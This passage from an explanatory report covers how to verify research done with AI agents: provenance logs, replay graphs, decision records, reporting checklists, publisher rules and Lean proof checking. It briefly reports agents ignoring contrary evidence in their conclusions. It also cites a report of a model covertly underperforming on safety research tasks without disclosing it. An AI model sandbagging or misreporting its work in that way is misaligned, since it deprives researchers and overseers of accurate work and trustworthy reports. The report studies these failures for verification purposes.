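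*Beyond fabrication* is mainly about misattributed numbers, which are harder to catch than invented ones. In the tone study, for example, an agent might report the estimate for banks as the estimate for all companies. A program that checked only whether each number in the paper appeared somewhere in the output would miss this error.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), based on 100 research tasks, also lists agents that noticed evidence against a result during the analysis but ignored it in their conclusions. A reader of such an agent's paper would have no way to know the evidence existed.

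### What agents' own checks establish

Many systems check their own work before releasing it, but these checks are useful only if they apply a sound standard. In a test by Beel and colleagues, The AI Scientist's automated reviewer recommended rejecting all seven of the system's papers. It also rejected nine of ten papers by people, including four of the five that human reviewers had accepted, and it missed the most serious errors in the system's papers. Other automated reviewers have been too lenient. According to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, AI reviewers in one experiment accepted fabricated papers at rates of up to 82%.

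*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "verification gap" for the difference between what agents can produce and what outsiders can check. The study examined what the developers of 24 research systems, mostly in computing, had disclosed.

| What the developers provided | Share of 24 systems |
|---|---|
| Code | 83% |
| Random seeds or records of runs | 38% |
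| Any method for checking that an idea was new | 38% |

Nine of the systems could run an experiment, evaluate the result and use it to decide what to do next. In seven, the evaluation was only a mechanical rerun, which can show that the program works and produces a certain number, but not that the number supports the paper's claim. The developers of another system claimed a stronger check, without outside confirmation. Only CAMEO, a materials-science system that predates LLM agents, had an externally validated check as part of this cycle. Ding and colleagues warn that their two coders agreed less often about autonomy and novelty checks than about which materials the developers had released, so these counts are approximate.

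An agent's checks of its own work provide much stronger evidence when the outcome doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Ding and colleagues give the example of FunSearch, which ran each program a model proposed through an automatic test and produced advances in mathematics. A laboratory measurement or a proof checker can also provide such a test. By contrast, ChemCrow's developers found that GPT-4, when used to evaluate the chemistry agent's results, could not reliably distinguish correct ones from flawed ones. No automatic test can settle a question such as whether tone predicts profits, so outsiders have to examine how the agent reached its answer.

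Luo and colleagues measured how much seeing the agent's records helps. They gave the model Gemini 2.5 Flash a set of research projects, half of which contained one of the four problems they had studied. They had planted some of these problems.

| What the auditing model received | Flawed projects it flagged | Sound projects it flagged | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 47% | 44% | 51% |
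| Paper, logs and code | 78% | 30% | 74% |

With only the paper, the model did about as well as chance. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites the same researchers' 2026 figures of 53.7% without the records and 81.5% with them. Logs and code clearly help, but the auditor still raised many false alarms. If 20 of every 100 submissions to a journal were flawed, an auditor with the error rates in the table would flag about 16 of them and 24 sound ones. An editor could use these flags to decide which papers to examine closely, but not to reject papers automatically.

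Experts can also check individual claims. For *Kosmos* (2025), an early system that carried out long investigations, experts marked a sample of its statements as supported or refuted. If an unclear statement left an expert unsure, the developers clarified it or added information and asked again. Ordinary readers don't get this help, so the procedure may make the reports look more reliable than they would be in use. Even when most statements are accurate, a conclusion that depends on several of them can be unreliable, because each one adds another chance of error.

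*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a way to test auditors. Its developers took 50 claims from each of three research agents, including Kosmos, and altered 25 to exaggerate the results. They could then count the exaggerations an auditor missed and the unaltered claims it wrongly flagged. They also used auditing agents during their own project to prevent leaks of test data and detect forbidden downloads.

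### Discovery, priority and human guidance

*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani et al., 2026), a roadmap published by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, argues that verifying a candidate discovery is now harder than producing one. As of July 2026, it found no confirmed case of an agent making a genuinely new discovery and validating it in the laboratory without human help. Laboratories had confirmed several hypotheses from AI systems, including possible new uses for existing drugs, but people had chosen the problems and carried out the physical experiments.

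Novelty can be particularly hard to verify. Researchers on a well-known automated materials discovery project published a correction saying that their "novel" compounds were new to the prediction system, not to science. They also removed a compound that had been in the training data. At least one other celebrated result was a mechanism that a human laboratory had already established but not yet published.

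A similar dispute followed in September 2026, when Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that his former team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. *The New York Times*'s *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026) reports that Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team could not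 see them.

The disputes over priority and human guidance require different evidence. Dated files from Copenhagen could show what the team knew and when. To judge how independently the agents worked, outsiders would need the original instructions and a record of every time someone told an agent to pursue or drop a lead. A log of only the 21 hours would leave out choices people made beforehand, such as which databases to search and what kind of enzyme to look for. Neither kind of evidence would show what the enzyme system does, which was still unknown in early October.

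### Recording where a result came from

A provenance record links a result to the data, prompts, code and decisions that produced it. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, published a general model for such records, called PROV. The model has three basic types of record. An entity is a thing, such as a dataset, a prompt or a table. An activity, such as running a script, happens over time, using some entities and generating others. An agent is any person, organisation or software responsible for an activity.

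Suppose an AI agent has carried out the tone study and its draft states that a one-point rise in tone predicts profits 0.8 percentage points higher. A reader who doubts this could trace the claim through the record to the original reports.

| Item | Type in PROV | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence in the draft | Entity | When the AI agent wrote it and which results file it cites |
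| The results file | Entity | The estimate of 0.8 |
| The regression | Activity | The script, the input files, the time and the software versions |
| The tone scores | Entity | 5,000 scores, one for each report |
| The scoring run | Activity | The model version, prompt, settings and raw replies |
| The company reports | Entity | 5,000 files and their sources |
| The researcher and the AI agent | Agents | Who requested each step and which software carried it out |

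The record also needs to distinguish between versions of a file. A common method is to store a fingerprint, or hash, which is a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if even one character does. Suppose the AI agent wrote the sentence, then found 140 duplicate reports, removed them and reran the regression, which now gave 0.5. The results file would no longer match the fingerprint stored with the sentence, so the software could flag the sentence as out of date. Without the record, a reader would see 0.8 in the paper and 0.5 in the results file, and couldn't tell whether the agent had made up the number or failed to update it.

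Older provenance systems mostly recorded fixed sequences of steps, but an AI agent decides what to do as it goes. Some researchers have extended provenance models to cover an agent's prompts and decisions by adding recording code to its tools and its calls to the AI model. Brueckner and colleagues prefer that the agent not keep this record itself. Their research assistant, K-Dense BYOK, runs on the user's own computer, and the surrounding application logs each action with the tool, its inputs, the time, the model and the files involved. The agent has no tool for writing to this log. It records its hypotheses, methods and conclusions in a separate notebook, where it can correct an entry only by adding a new one.

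The application also labels each link between an action and a file by how certain it is. If the agent uses a tool that names the file, the application labels the link as observed. When the agent runs a script, the application can't track what happens inside the script, so it compares the project folder before and after the run. If two scripts ran so close together that either could have changed a file, it labels the link as inferred. A link supported only by the agent's own report stays labelled as declared.

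The log still lacks some of the information in the table above, including software library versions and random seeds, which Brueckner and colleagues call the most important gap to close. Their paper cites a study of 10,388 biomedical analysis notebooks written by human researchers. Only 1,203 ran without an error, and 879 gave the original result. Missing or unusable libraries were the most common cause of failure.

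Brueckner and colleagues compared their assistant, K-Dense BYOK, with two commercial assistants on 20 research prompts. K-Dense BYOK earned 64.5% of the points for work that others could rerun and trace, while the commercial assistants earned 38.3% and 26.0%. But the researchers work for the company that develops K-Dense BYOK and ran the comparison themselves, and the single AI judge could identify which system had produced which files. The comparison covered only the files each assistant delivered, so it doesn't show whether the log helps anyone find errors.

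Someone could also edit a log afterwards. In a hash-chained notebook, each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous entry, so changing an old entry breaks the match with the next one. This exposes small alterations, but a person who controls the whole notebook could rewrite it and recompute every fingerprint. To guard against this, the researcher can send the latest fingerprint to a journal or public archive as she works. Any later version of the notebook then has to match a fingerprint that she can't change.

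### Replaying an agent's work

A provenance record can also let someone repeat part of a study without starting again. Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, arrange an agent's work as a graph in which each step declares the earlier steps it depends on. Each step v has an identity computed from its own specification, its inputs and the identities of those earlier steps:

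kᵥ = h(σᵥ, xᵥ, {kᵤ})

Here σᵥ is the specification, xᵥ the inputs, kᵤ the identity of an earlier step u, and h a function that turns them all into a fingerprint. The software reuses the stored result if the step's identity hasn't changed, and otherwise reruns the step and everything that depends on it.

In the tone study, adding company size to the regression would change the identities of the regression and the results section. The 5,000 scores would stay the same because they don't depend on the regression. An agent without such a graph might score all the reports again, and the new scores could differ slightly. The researcher then wouldn't know how much of the change in her estimate came from adding company size.

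Rosen and Rosen, who work at ThruWire, tested the method on two tasks that involved updating a policy memo. When they changed material unrelated to the memo's conclusion, their graph-based system left the final text unchanged in every run. Ordinary agents rewrote the memo and often brought in the irrelevant material. When a change did affect the conclusion, both approaches included it in the final memo, but only their system kept all the intermediate documents consistent.

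*R-LAM* (Sureshkumar, 2026) proposes a similar graph that also keeps failed actions. If a script crashes and the agent tries another method, the record links the second attempt to the first. A reader can then count how many analyses came before the reported one, even when the agent leaves failed runs out of its paper. A researcher can also branch off from any point, for example to try a different scoring prompt, without changing the original record.

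Replay in these systems restores stored outputs, so it can't show whether the model would give the reports the same scores again.

### Recording the decisions that AI shaped

A log of prompts and files can run to thousands of lines without showing which choices mattered or who made them. Journals usually ask authors only whether they used AI. *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (Trattner, 2026) argues that authors should also report which choices AI shaped. It proposes that researchers keep a short record during the work so that others can check those choices.

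UC OSPO Network's *who did the thinking* describes a review of 547 environmental science papers that used language models. The papers routinely named the model but almost never recorded which methods it had suggested or which suggestions the researchers had accepted, rejected or revised. Git, a program many researchers use to track changes to their code, doesn't provide this information, because it records who saved a change but not who had the idea.

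A record for the tone study might look like this invented example.

| Decision | Who suggested it | Alternative | Reason for the choice | Had anyone seen the results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure profit as a share of assets | Researcher | Profit in dollars | Allows comparison of large and small companies | No |
| Leave out banks | AI agent | Keep them | Their accounts follow different rules | No |
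| Drop the ten most extreme profits | AI agent | Keep them | They had a large influence on the estimate | Yes |

The last row is the most worrying, because the agent suggested dropping the companies after seeing how they affected the answer. A general statement that AI "assisted with data analysis" would not distinguish this decision from the other two. *Disclosure is not documentation* argues that a brief statement may be enough for spelling corrections, but not when AI has affected the substance of the work.

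An experiment by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, suggests why researchers should write the record as they go. They asked 50 specialists in causal analysis to study a dataset with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin toss determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists, who didn't know this, chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

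When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. They could recall most of their decisions accurately. A record written from memory at the end of a project might therefore list the decisions accurately but attribute nearly all of them to the researcher. Software could reduce this problem by saving the agent's suggestion before the researcher chooses, though this wouldn't show whether she would have made the same choice without the suggestion.

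### What a log cannot prove

A study can be flawed even if its log is complete and unaltered. If the model misread the legal language in bank reports, the log will show every step from the wrong scores to the final estimate, and only comparing the scores with expert judgement will reveal the error.

A log also can't establish why a model did something. It can include the model's own explanation, but Brueckner and colleagues point out that such explanations are unreliable. Low effort may be equally hard to recognise. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reported that one of the company's models had done worse work on some research without disclosing it. An auditor who sees an agent abandon a promising method after one failed attempt may not be able to tell whether this was a mistake, a reasonable decision or a deliberate failure.

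The log of a single project also can't show where an idea came from. A model may generate a hypothesis that resembles something in its training data, and a record that begins with the researcher's first prompt won't contain the source. For example, the agent in the tone study could propose a "new" measure of optimism taken from a thesis that neither the researcher nor the journal's reviewers have read. They would have to search the literature to find the thesis.

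The hardest omission to detect is work done outside the logged run. K-Dense BYOK doesn't yet record steps on rented remote computers, and no local log would cover a conversation on the researcher's phone. She could also run the whole study ten times and submit only the run with the strongest result. That run's log could be entirely accurate, with its hash chain intact, and still show no sign of the other nine. If she had to register each run with an outside archive before starting it, missing runs would be easier to notice, though she could still leave some unregistered.

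## Reporting checklists and publishers' rules

Most readers judge a study from the paper and perhaps a short appendix, rather than a log of thousands of model calls, so the authors have to choose which details to put there. Someone repeating the labelling of hostile comments on the two news sites, for example, would need the comments, the exact model, its settings, the prompt and the rule for turning the model's replies into labels. A reader deciding whether to believe the result would also want to know how often the labels were wrong, whether errors were equally common on both sites, and how much the labels changed between runs.

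Reporting guidelines list the details a paper should include. Medical researchers have long used them, such as CONSORT for clinical trials, and groups in several fields have now written versions for language models. Journals and preprint servers have their own rules, mostly about disclosure and who is responsible for a model's mistakes.

### How experts chose the items in GUIDE-LLM

In *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues introduced GUIDE-LLM, a checklist for behavioural and social science studies. They built it with the Delphi method, in which experts vote independently over several rounds and the organisers revise the proposals between rounds. Ten organisers drafted 29 items, drawing on earlier guidelines and their own experience as authors, reviewers and editors.

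In September and October 2025, 68 experts rated each item from −2 (strongly exclude) to +2 (strongly include). Only one item, the environmental impact of the models, had a negative average. The organisers dropped it and merged items that overlapped, which left 22. In the second round, which ended in March 2026, 80 experts voted on whether to include each one. Fourteen items received more than two-thirds of the votes, the threshold the organisers had announced beforehand.

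| Group | Items | Votes to include |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The model's role in the project | 97.5% |
| | Degree of automation | 73.8% |
| Model | Name, exact version and date of access | 100% |
| | Means of access, such as an API or a chat window | 85.0% |
| | Settings and number of runs | 93.8% |
| | Customisation | 83.8% |
| | Memory between interactions | 78.8% |
| Prompts | Exact prompts | 98.8% |
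| | System prompt | 87.5% |
| Data | Handling of personal or sensitive data | 75.0% |
| Validation | Human validation of the output | 85.0% |
| | Processing of the output, such as filtering | 77.5% |
| Reproducibility | Code for the calls to the model | 85.0% |
| Competing interests | Funding and other ties, including free computing | 72.5% |

The item on conversation transcripts fell one vote short of approval, with 53 of 80 experts in favour. The experts also rejected items on comparison with other models or methods (48.8% in favour), the explanation of the prompt's design (36.2%) and training-data leakage (56.2%). Leakage occurs when a study's materials were in the model's training data, so the model may simply reproduce memorised answers. The other rejected items covered bias, ethics, computing resources and the reasons for choosing a model.

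Several experts told the organisers informally that they considered these items important but had voted against them because they don't apply to every study. The online version of the checklist therefore lists all eight as optional. For a labelling study, leaving out the comparison with other models is a serious gap. A researcher whose result depended on a single provider, like the "management clarity" finding from earnings calls, could complete all 14 items honestly without telling her readers that other models disagreed.

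The vote also has limits as evidence. The organisers wrote all the original items, and the checklist included none of the panel's few suggestions for new ones. The experts could become co-authors by taking part. Of the 80 in the second round, 68 were in North America or Europe. The result shows which details these experts want papers to report, but not that reporting them makes findings more reliable.

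### The same study reported badly and well

Suppose the researcher used Orion 3, an invented commercial model, to label 1,000 comments from each news site. The table shows two ways she could complete the main items.

| Item | Poor answer | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Role | "We used ChatGPT to analyse comments" | The model labelled 2,000 comments as hostile or harmless and did nothing else |
| Automation | "Semi-automated" | The model labelled every comment without help; two people then checked a sample |
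| Model | "ChatGPT" | Orion 3 Large, version of 14 August 2026, accessed on 3–5 November 2026 |
| Access and memory | "Online" | The provider's API, with a separate call for each comment and no memory between calls |
| Settings and runs | "Default settings" | Temperature 0.7, at most five tokens per reply, no seed available; five runs, with the majority label used |
| Prompts | "We asked whether each comment was hostile" | Full text in the appendix, with the definition of "hostile" and four examples; no system prompt |
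| Human validation | "We checked the labels and found them accurate" | Two coders who couldn't see the model's labels read 200 random comments per site; the model found 34 of 40 hostile comments on each site, and wrongly flagged 8 of 160 harmless ones on site A and 16 of 160 on site B |
| Processing | Blank | Fourteen replies contained neither label, so the script repeated those calls once |
| Code | "Available on request" | In a public archive, with all 10,000 replies |

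The poor answers don't identify the model. Feuerriegel and colleagues point out that "ChatGPT" can refer to several models, each with its own versions, and that hidden instructions can make the same model behave differently in a chat window. Developers also release open models in different sizes under one version number.

The human validation entry is the most useful for judging the finding. It shows that the model wrongly flagged harmless comments twice as often on site B, so the measured difference between the sites may not be real. But GUIDE-LLM doesn't require error rates for each group. The researcher could complete the item by truthfully reporting only that the model and the coders agreed on 91% of comments, which would hide the problem.

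Feuerriegel and colleagues deliberately set no method or threshold for validation. They note that checking everything by hand can be impractical, for instance in an AI-assisted literature search, and that human labels can also be biased. This flexibility makes sense for a checklist that covers so many kinds of research, but it means that a reviewer of a labelling study should ask for the errors in each group even if the form is complete.

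### Where other guidelines ask for more

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) is a longer set of recommendations by twenty-two researchers. It distinguishes what authors must do from what they should do, and both vary with the type of study. Authors may depart from a "should" but are expected to explain why.

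| Detail | GUIDE-LLM | Software engineering guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version and date | Core item | Must report |
| Prompts | Core item | Must publish, unless confidential |
| Repeated runs | Core item, but only the number | Should repeat the experiment and justify the number |
| Human validation | Core item | Should do, where no suitable benchmark or metric exists |
| Open-weight model for comparison | Optional, as part of comparing models | Should include; must in benchmarking studies |
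| Training-data leakage | Optional | Must discuss |
| Full record of prompts and replies | Optional | Should publish; must in studies of how engineers use models |
| Competing interests | Core item | Not one of the eight guidelines |

The comparison with an open-weight model would help later researchers most, since they could still rerun it. Baltes and colleagues make exceptions where the model is incidental to the study or where using a second model would be impractical, for example because people would have to do every task twice. They also tell reviewers not to penalise authors if the open model does worse.

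GUIDE-LLM accepts "one run" as a complete answer about repeated runs, whereas Baltes and colleagues want researchers to repeat the experiment and justify the number of repetitions, either with a statistical calculation in advance or by adding runs until the average and spread stabilize. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera likewise base the number on how much the results vary. For encoder models such as RoBERTa, which researchers often train themselves, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera also want researchers to provide the random seeds, the training settings and, where appropriate, the training data and the finished model.

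*SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a reporting standard for software engineering tools, covers the statistics in more detail, including the number of runs, a confidence interval and a measure of stability such as the standard deviation. Suppose five runs of a labelling model have accuracies of 89%, 90%, 91%, 92% and 93%. The average is 91% and the standard deviation is 1.6 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the average of about 89% to 93%. With the same spread over 20 runs, the interval would be 90.3% to 91.7%. A reader who saw only "91%" couldn't tell these cases apart. Neither interval covers the uncertainty from testing the model on a limited sample of texts, so authors should say which kind of variation their interval describes.

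Extra runs cost money, but often much less than human coders. Baltes and colleagues cite a study in which labelling with GPT-4 took two days and cost $122, while a comparable project with crowd workers took several weeks and cost $4,508. Ten runs of the model would have cost about a quarter as much as the crowd workers.

Medicine has its own guideline, *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant and colleagues, 2025). According to Feuerriegel and colleagues, authors who follow it report the exact medical task, the patients, where in their care the model would be used, and whether patients and the public helped design the study. It also covers bias, which GUIDE-LLM leaves optional. These details matter because a model that summarises adults' hospital records well may do badly on children's, and a doctor can't judge that risk without knowing whose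 records the researchers used to test the model. The guideline is less suitable outside medicine. It doesn't cover simulated survey participants, a common use in social science, and Baltes and colleagues find that it lacks guidance on benchmarks and on the software around a model.

Coqueret and colleagues wrote a reporting standard for articles and replication packages, and guidance for the data editors who check them. The standard treats a model's outputs as draws from a distribution, so a data editor can't take different labels in a new run as proof of a mistake. A package that names only the model and prompt is incomplete, because the results of a rerun also depend on the hardware and software.

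In his 2024 talk, Vilhuber, one of the standard's authors, had already sorted the data in such projects into three kinds: the data used to train the model, the data the researcher analyses, and the model's output. He wants authors to explain where the training and analysis data came from, whether others can get them, and whether they still exist. Some material can't go into a package. *Curation and Reproducibility in an Artificial Intelligence World* warns that privacy may prevent researchers from releasing a model they have tuned on their own data. The stored output then matters even more, provided it contains nothing private.

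### Disclosure, authorship and responsibility

The main editors' bodies ruled out AI authorship soon after ChatGPT appeared. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct, stated in 2023 that an AI tool can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for the work, declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors took the same position that year. Under both sets of rules, the human authors are responsible for everything in the paper, including any part a model produced.

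Rules on disclosure vary more. COPE's statement covers writing, images, data collection and analysis, and requires authors to name the tool and explain its use in the methods section. *Nature* also requires disclosure in the methods, but exempts copy-editing. *Science* banned AI-generated text in January 2023 and relaxed the ban that November, asking authors to give the tool's version and the full prompt. The ACM permits generative AI if authors fully disclose it. According to Baltes and colleagues, the ACM suggests doing this in the acknowledgements and advises authors to disclose a use if they are unsure whether they need to. Baltes and colleagues also cite an argument for using the methods section instead, because readers easily miss the acknowledgements.

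Where a paper discloses its use of AI matters less than how much detail it gives, since a general statement that AI helped with the analysis doesn't show which decisions it shaped. Some journals' older rules for experiments are much more specific. For example, one journal's *Data and AI policies* require authors to publish the instructions they gave to participants, with screenshots for computerised experiments and an English translation if the originals were in another language. A prompt that tells a model how to label data does the same job as those instructions, so an editor could reasonably expect authors to publish it in the same form.

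Baltes and colleagues suggest that reviewers treat a missing version number or setting as a minor revision, unless the gap hides a deeper problem. They consider a missing or formulaic discussion of limitations more serious. If a paper still contains a chatbot's remarks about itself, the authors evidently didn't read it carefully, and the editor may have grounds to reject it. A reviewer who only suspects undisclosed use should take the matter to the editor, and nobody should accuse the authors without clear evidence. The seriousness of undisclosed use depends on what the model did. A few word choices hardly matter, but invented data would destroy the paper's contribution.

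### arXiv's ban and monthly cap

Preprint servers have to enforce their rules without full peer review. arXiv bans authors for a year if they submit model output they haven't checked. The rule penalises carelessness but still allows authors to use a model, which fits the principle that authors are responsible for the whole paper. But it can deter only carelessness that leaves evidence. A moderator can easily show that a reference doesn't exist, but can't tell from a manuscript that a model has mislabelled a tenth of the data. Even so, most of the fake references in arXiv submissions passed moderation.

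On 1 October 2026, arXiv also limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026) describes the cap as a stopgap response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose about 4% in October, to a record 42,152, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (*Times Higher Education*, November 2026).

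Submissions might have risen even more without the cap. But the cap can restrain only people who would otherwise have submitted more than two papers in a month. It can't stop growth from more people submitting one or two each, and a prolific team can share its papers among several submitters. The monthly total also doesn't show whether the share of thin papers fell. The cap also affects a careful researcher who finishes three good papers at once, whereas the ban at least depends on the paper's content.

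### Whether authors comply

Many authors appear to ignore disclosure rules. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing*, found that 70% of the 5,114 journals they examined had a policy on AI, usually requiring disclosure. They also searched the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023, and only 76, or 0.1%, disclosed using AI. Many of the other authors won't have used a model, or may have used one only in ways their journal exempts, so 0.1% isn't the compliance rate, but it is far too low to reflect how common AI-assisted writing had become. AI use in writing grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one, though a rule that only requires disclosure isn't necessarily meant to reduce use.

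Authors have a reason not to disclose their use of AI. Baltes and colleagues note that some fear reviewers will consider their work less original, and cite evidence that disclosure can reduce trust in authors. Baltes and colleagues respond that the ACM's rule is clear and that a disclosure takes only a sentence or two. That is true, but authors who disclose may still be at a disadvantage compared with those who don't. Editors could reduce this disadvantage by asking every author the same specific questions, so that an answer looks routine.

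Even papers that openly study or use a model often leave out basic details, as did the software engineering papers that named only "ChatGPT" or "LLM". Baltes and colleagues also cite a survey of 572 benchmarks for testing models on code, released between 2014 and 2025. Of these, 64% evaluated models in a single pass without controlling for randomness, and 82.5% didn't address the possibility that models had already seen the test material.

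Checklists seem to improve reporting to some extent. Conferences on language technology introduced one in 2020, and Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 authors' responses to it. Papers reported more details, such as training settings and summary statistics, after the conferences adopted the checklist. Submissions with more "yes" answers were also more likely to be accepted. This could be because good reporting helps reviewers, or because careful researchers write better papers and also tick more boxes. Authors promised to release their code for only 46% of submissions, even with a reminder on the checklist.

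GUIDE-LLM is too recent for a similar test. Its panel finished voting in March 2026, so few studies designed with the final checklist can have been published yet.

### Box-ticking and correctness

Some of the experts who voted on GUIDE-LLM worried that a long form would burden authors, who would fill it in mechanically. Feuerriegel and colleagues reply that they cut the list from 29 items to 14 for this reason. They accept that authors can game any checklist, but say that in their experience supervising students and reviewing papers, people often omit even the model version or the prompt. A short list should work fairly well as a reminder for authors who forget such details, though it offers little protection against an author who wants to mislead.

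A complete form also can't establish that a result is correct, as the 91% agreement figure for the news sites shows. Feuerriegel and colleagues call reporting a necessary first step that doesn't guarantee full reproducibility. They also warn that researchers could game both the data and the analysis by adjusting prompts and settings, and suggest that the field may need more formal documentation, including preregistration. GUIDE-LLM records the final prompt but has no core item for earlier attempts, so a researcher could fill in the form accurately without disclosing that she tried different prompts until she got a significant result. Baltes and colleagues come closer to addressing this, since they want authors to describe how they developed their prompts, compared the versions and chose the final one.

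### Prompts in studies that use agents

Exact prompts are easy to publish when a script sends the same instructions with each of 2,000 comments, but an AI agent's prompts are much harder to report. The software may assemble a new prompt for every step from the user's request, stored instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier steps. Feuerriegel and colleagues accept that publishing every prompt word for word may be impractical, so they let authors provide the most complete documentation they can, such as source code, configuration files or a structured description of how the agent works.

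Baltes and colleagues go further, requiring authors who use an agent to describe its architecture and summarise its tools in the paper. Authors should also publish the stored instruction files and the full list of tools, because the wording of a tool's description, and even its place in the list, can affect which tool the model chooses. They should also publish a trace of each run that lists every tool call with its inputs and result, preferably in an open format that other software can read. Unlike the instruction files and tool list, the trace shows which instructions and tools the agent actually used.

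Keeping verbatim records is more practical than it first appears, because software can save them automatically and nobody has to print them in the paper. Confidential material and closed products are harder problems. If an agent reads patients' records or a company's private code, its log will contain them. Baltes and colleagues recommend that authors replace the sensitive parts and mark where they did so, or publish representative examples if they can't release the whole log. Some commercial agents show the user only the final answer, not the system prompt or the tool calls. Authors can then report only the product's version, the date and what they could observe, and state that the rest is unknown. They could also repeat the task with an open-source agent, whose instructions and tools anyone can inspect.

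## Checking model-assisted results before publication

Authors can report every prompt and setting and still be wrong, so someone also has to check the result itself. Some checks require almost no trust in the model that produced the result. A program can verify a mathematical proof step by step, whoever wrote it, and anyone with the data and code can rerun a regression to see whether it gives the published estimate. Other checks use a second model to evaluate the result, and that model may make the same mistakes as the first.

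### What a proof checker certifies

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs as code. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The check is the same whether a person or an AI model wrote the proof. *(auto)formalization, but why* (Lee, 2026) explains that a proof assistant such as Lean establishes the formal statement relative to the axioms and assumptions used.

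Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The real theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The faulty version is false because it covers all of Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as valid code, although it would reject any proof of it.

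A mistake that makes the theorem too easy is more dangerous. If the code required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, and Lean would accept a one-line proof of a statement with no bearing on Fermat's problem.

An expert can usually spot such mistakes by reading the statement, but some statements depend on a lot of other code. Human experts have carefully checked Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, but it lacks many advanced definitions. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 extra lines of code. When the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, the statement relied on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. According to Xena, the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, presumably because many possible errors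 in the definitions would have made the theorem false.

Readers also need to check which theorem the code covers. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers produced by its models, and about 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In around 38 of those cases, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. For a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, the code covered only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who saw that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it covered the main theorem.

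Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing step or add their own axioms, but a quick search will find both. Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, can also have faults, and its developers reported one in August 2026. Even so, the kernel is small and many people use and inspect it, so it is much less likely to contain a relevant error than a new proof hundreds of pages long. A sign error led to the retraction of three OpenAI papers, none of which had Lean code.

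A valid Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct. If a model translates a paper into Lean and one of the paper's steps fails, the model may prove the theorem another way. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) found that OpenAI's written and formal proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, did not correspond. Someone who only wants to know whether solutions to the equations can blow up can rely on the formal proof, as long as its statement is right. A mathematician who wants to reuse an argument from the paper has to check that argument separately.

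Bastounis and colleagues proved that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. This rules out a perfect automatic translator for every text, but an expert can still compare one short statement with one paper.

### Two results from October 2026

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any setting of n on-off switches satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three switches. Trying every setting takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis was that, for some fixed c greater than zero, every algorithm needs about 2^(cn) steps. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both released refutations found by their models, with Lean proofs.

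Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) pointed out two days later that OpenAI's Lean proof gave a slightly weaker bound than its paper. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) gives both:

paper: 2^O(n log log n / √log n)

Lean proof: 2^O(n (log log n)² / √log n)

The second is larger, but in both cases the exponent divided by n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed c. The Lean proof is therefore enough to refute the hypothesis, although it doesn't prove the exact speed stated in the paper.

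Szeider, of TU Wien, confirmed this the day after the release in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. He read the Lean statement and found that it correctly expressed the intended result with the weaker bound. He also calculated that the algorithm behind the paper's main theorem tries every setting unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. A programmer who read only that Lean had verified a faster algorithm for 3-SAT might wrongly expect it to be useful in practice.

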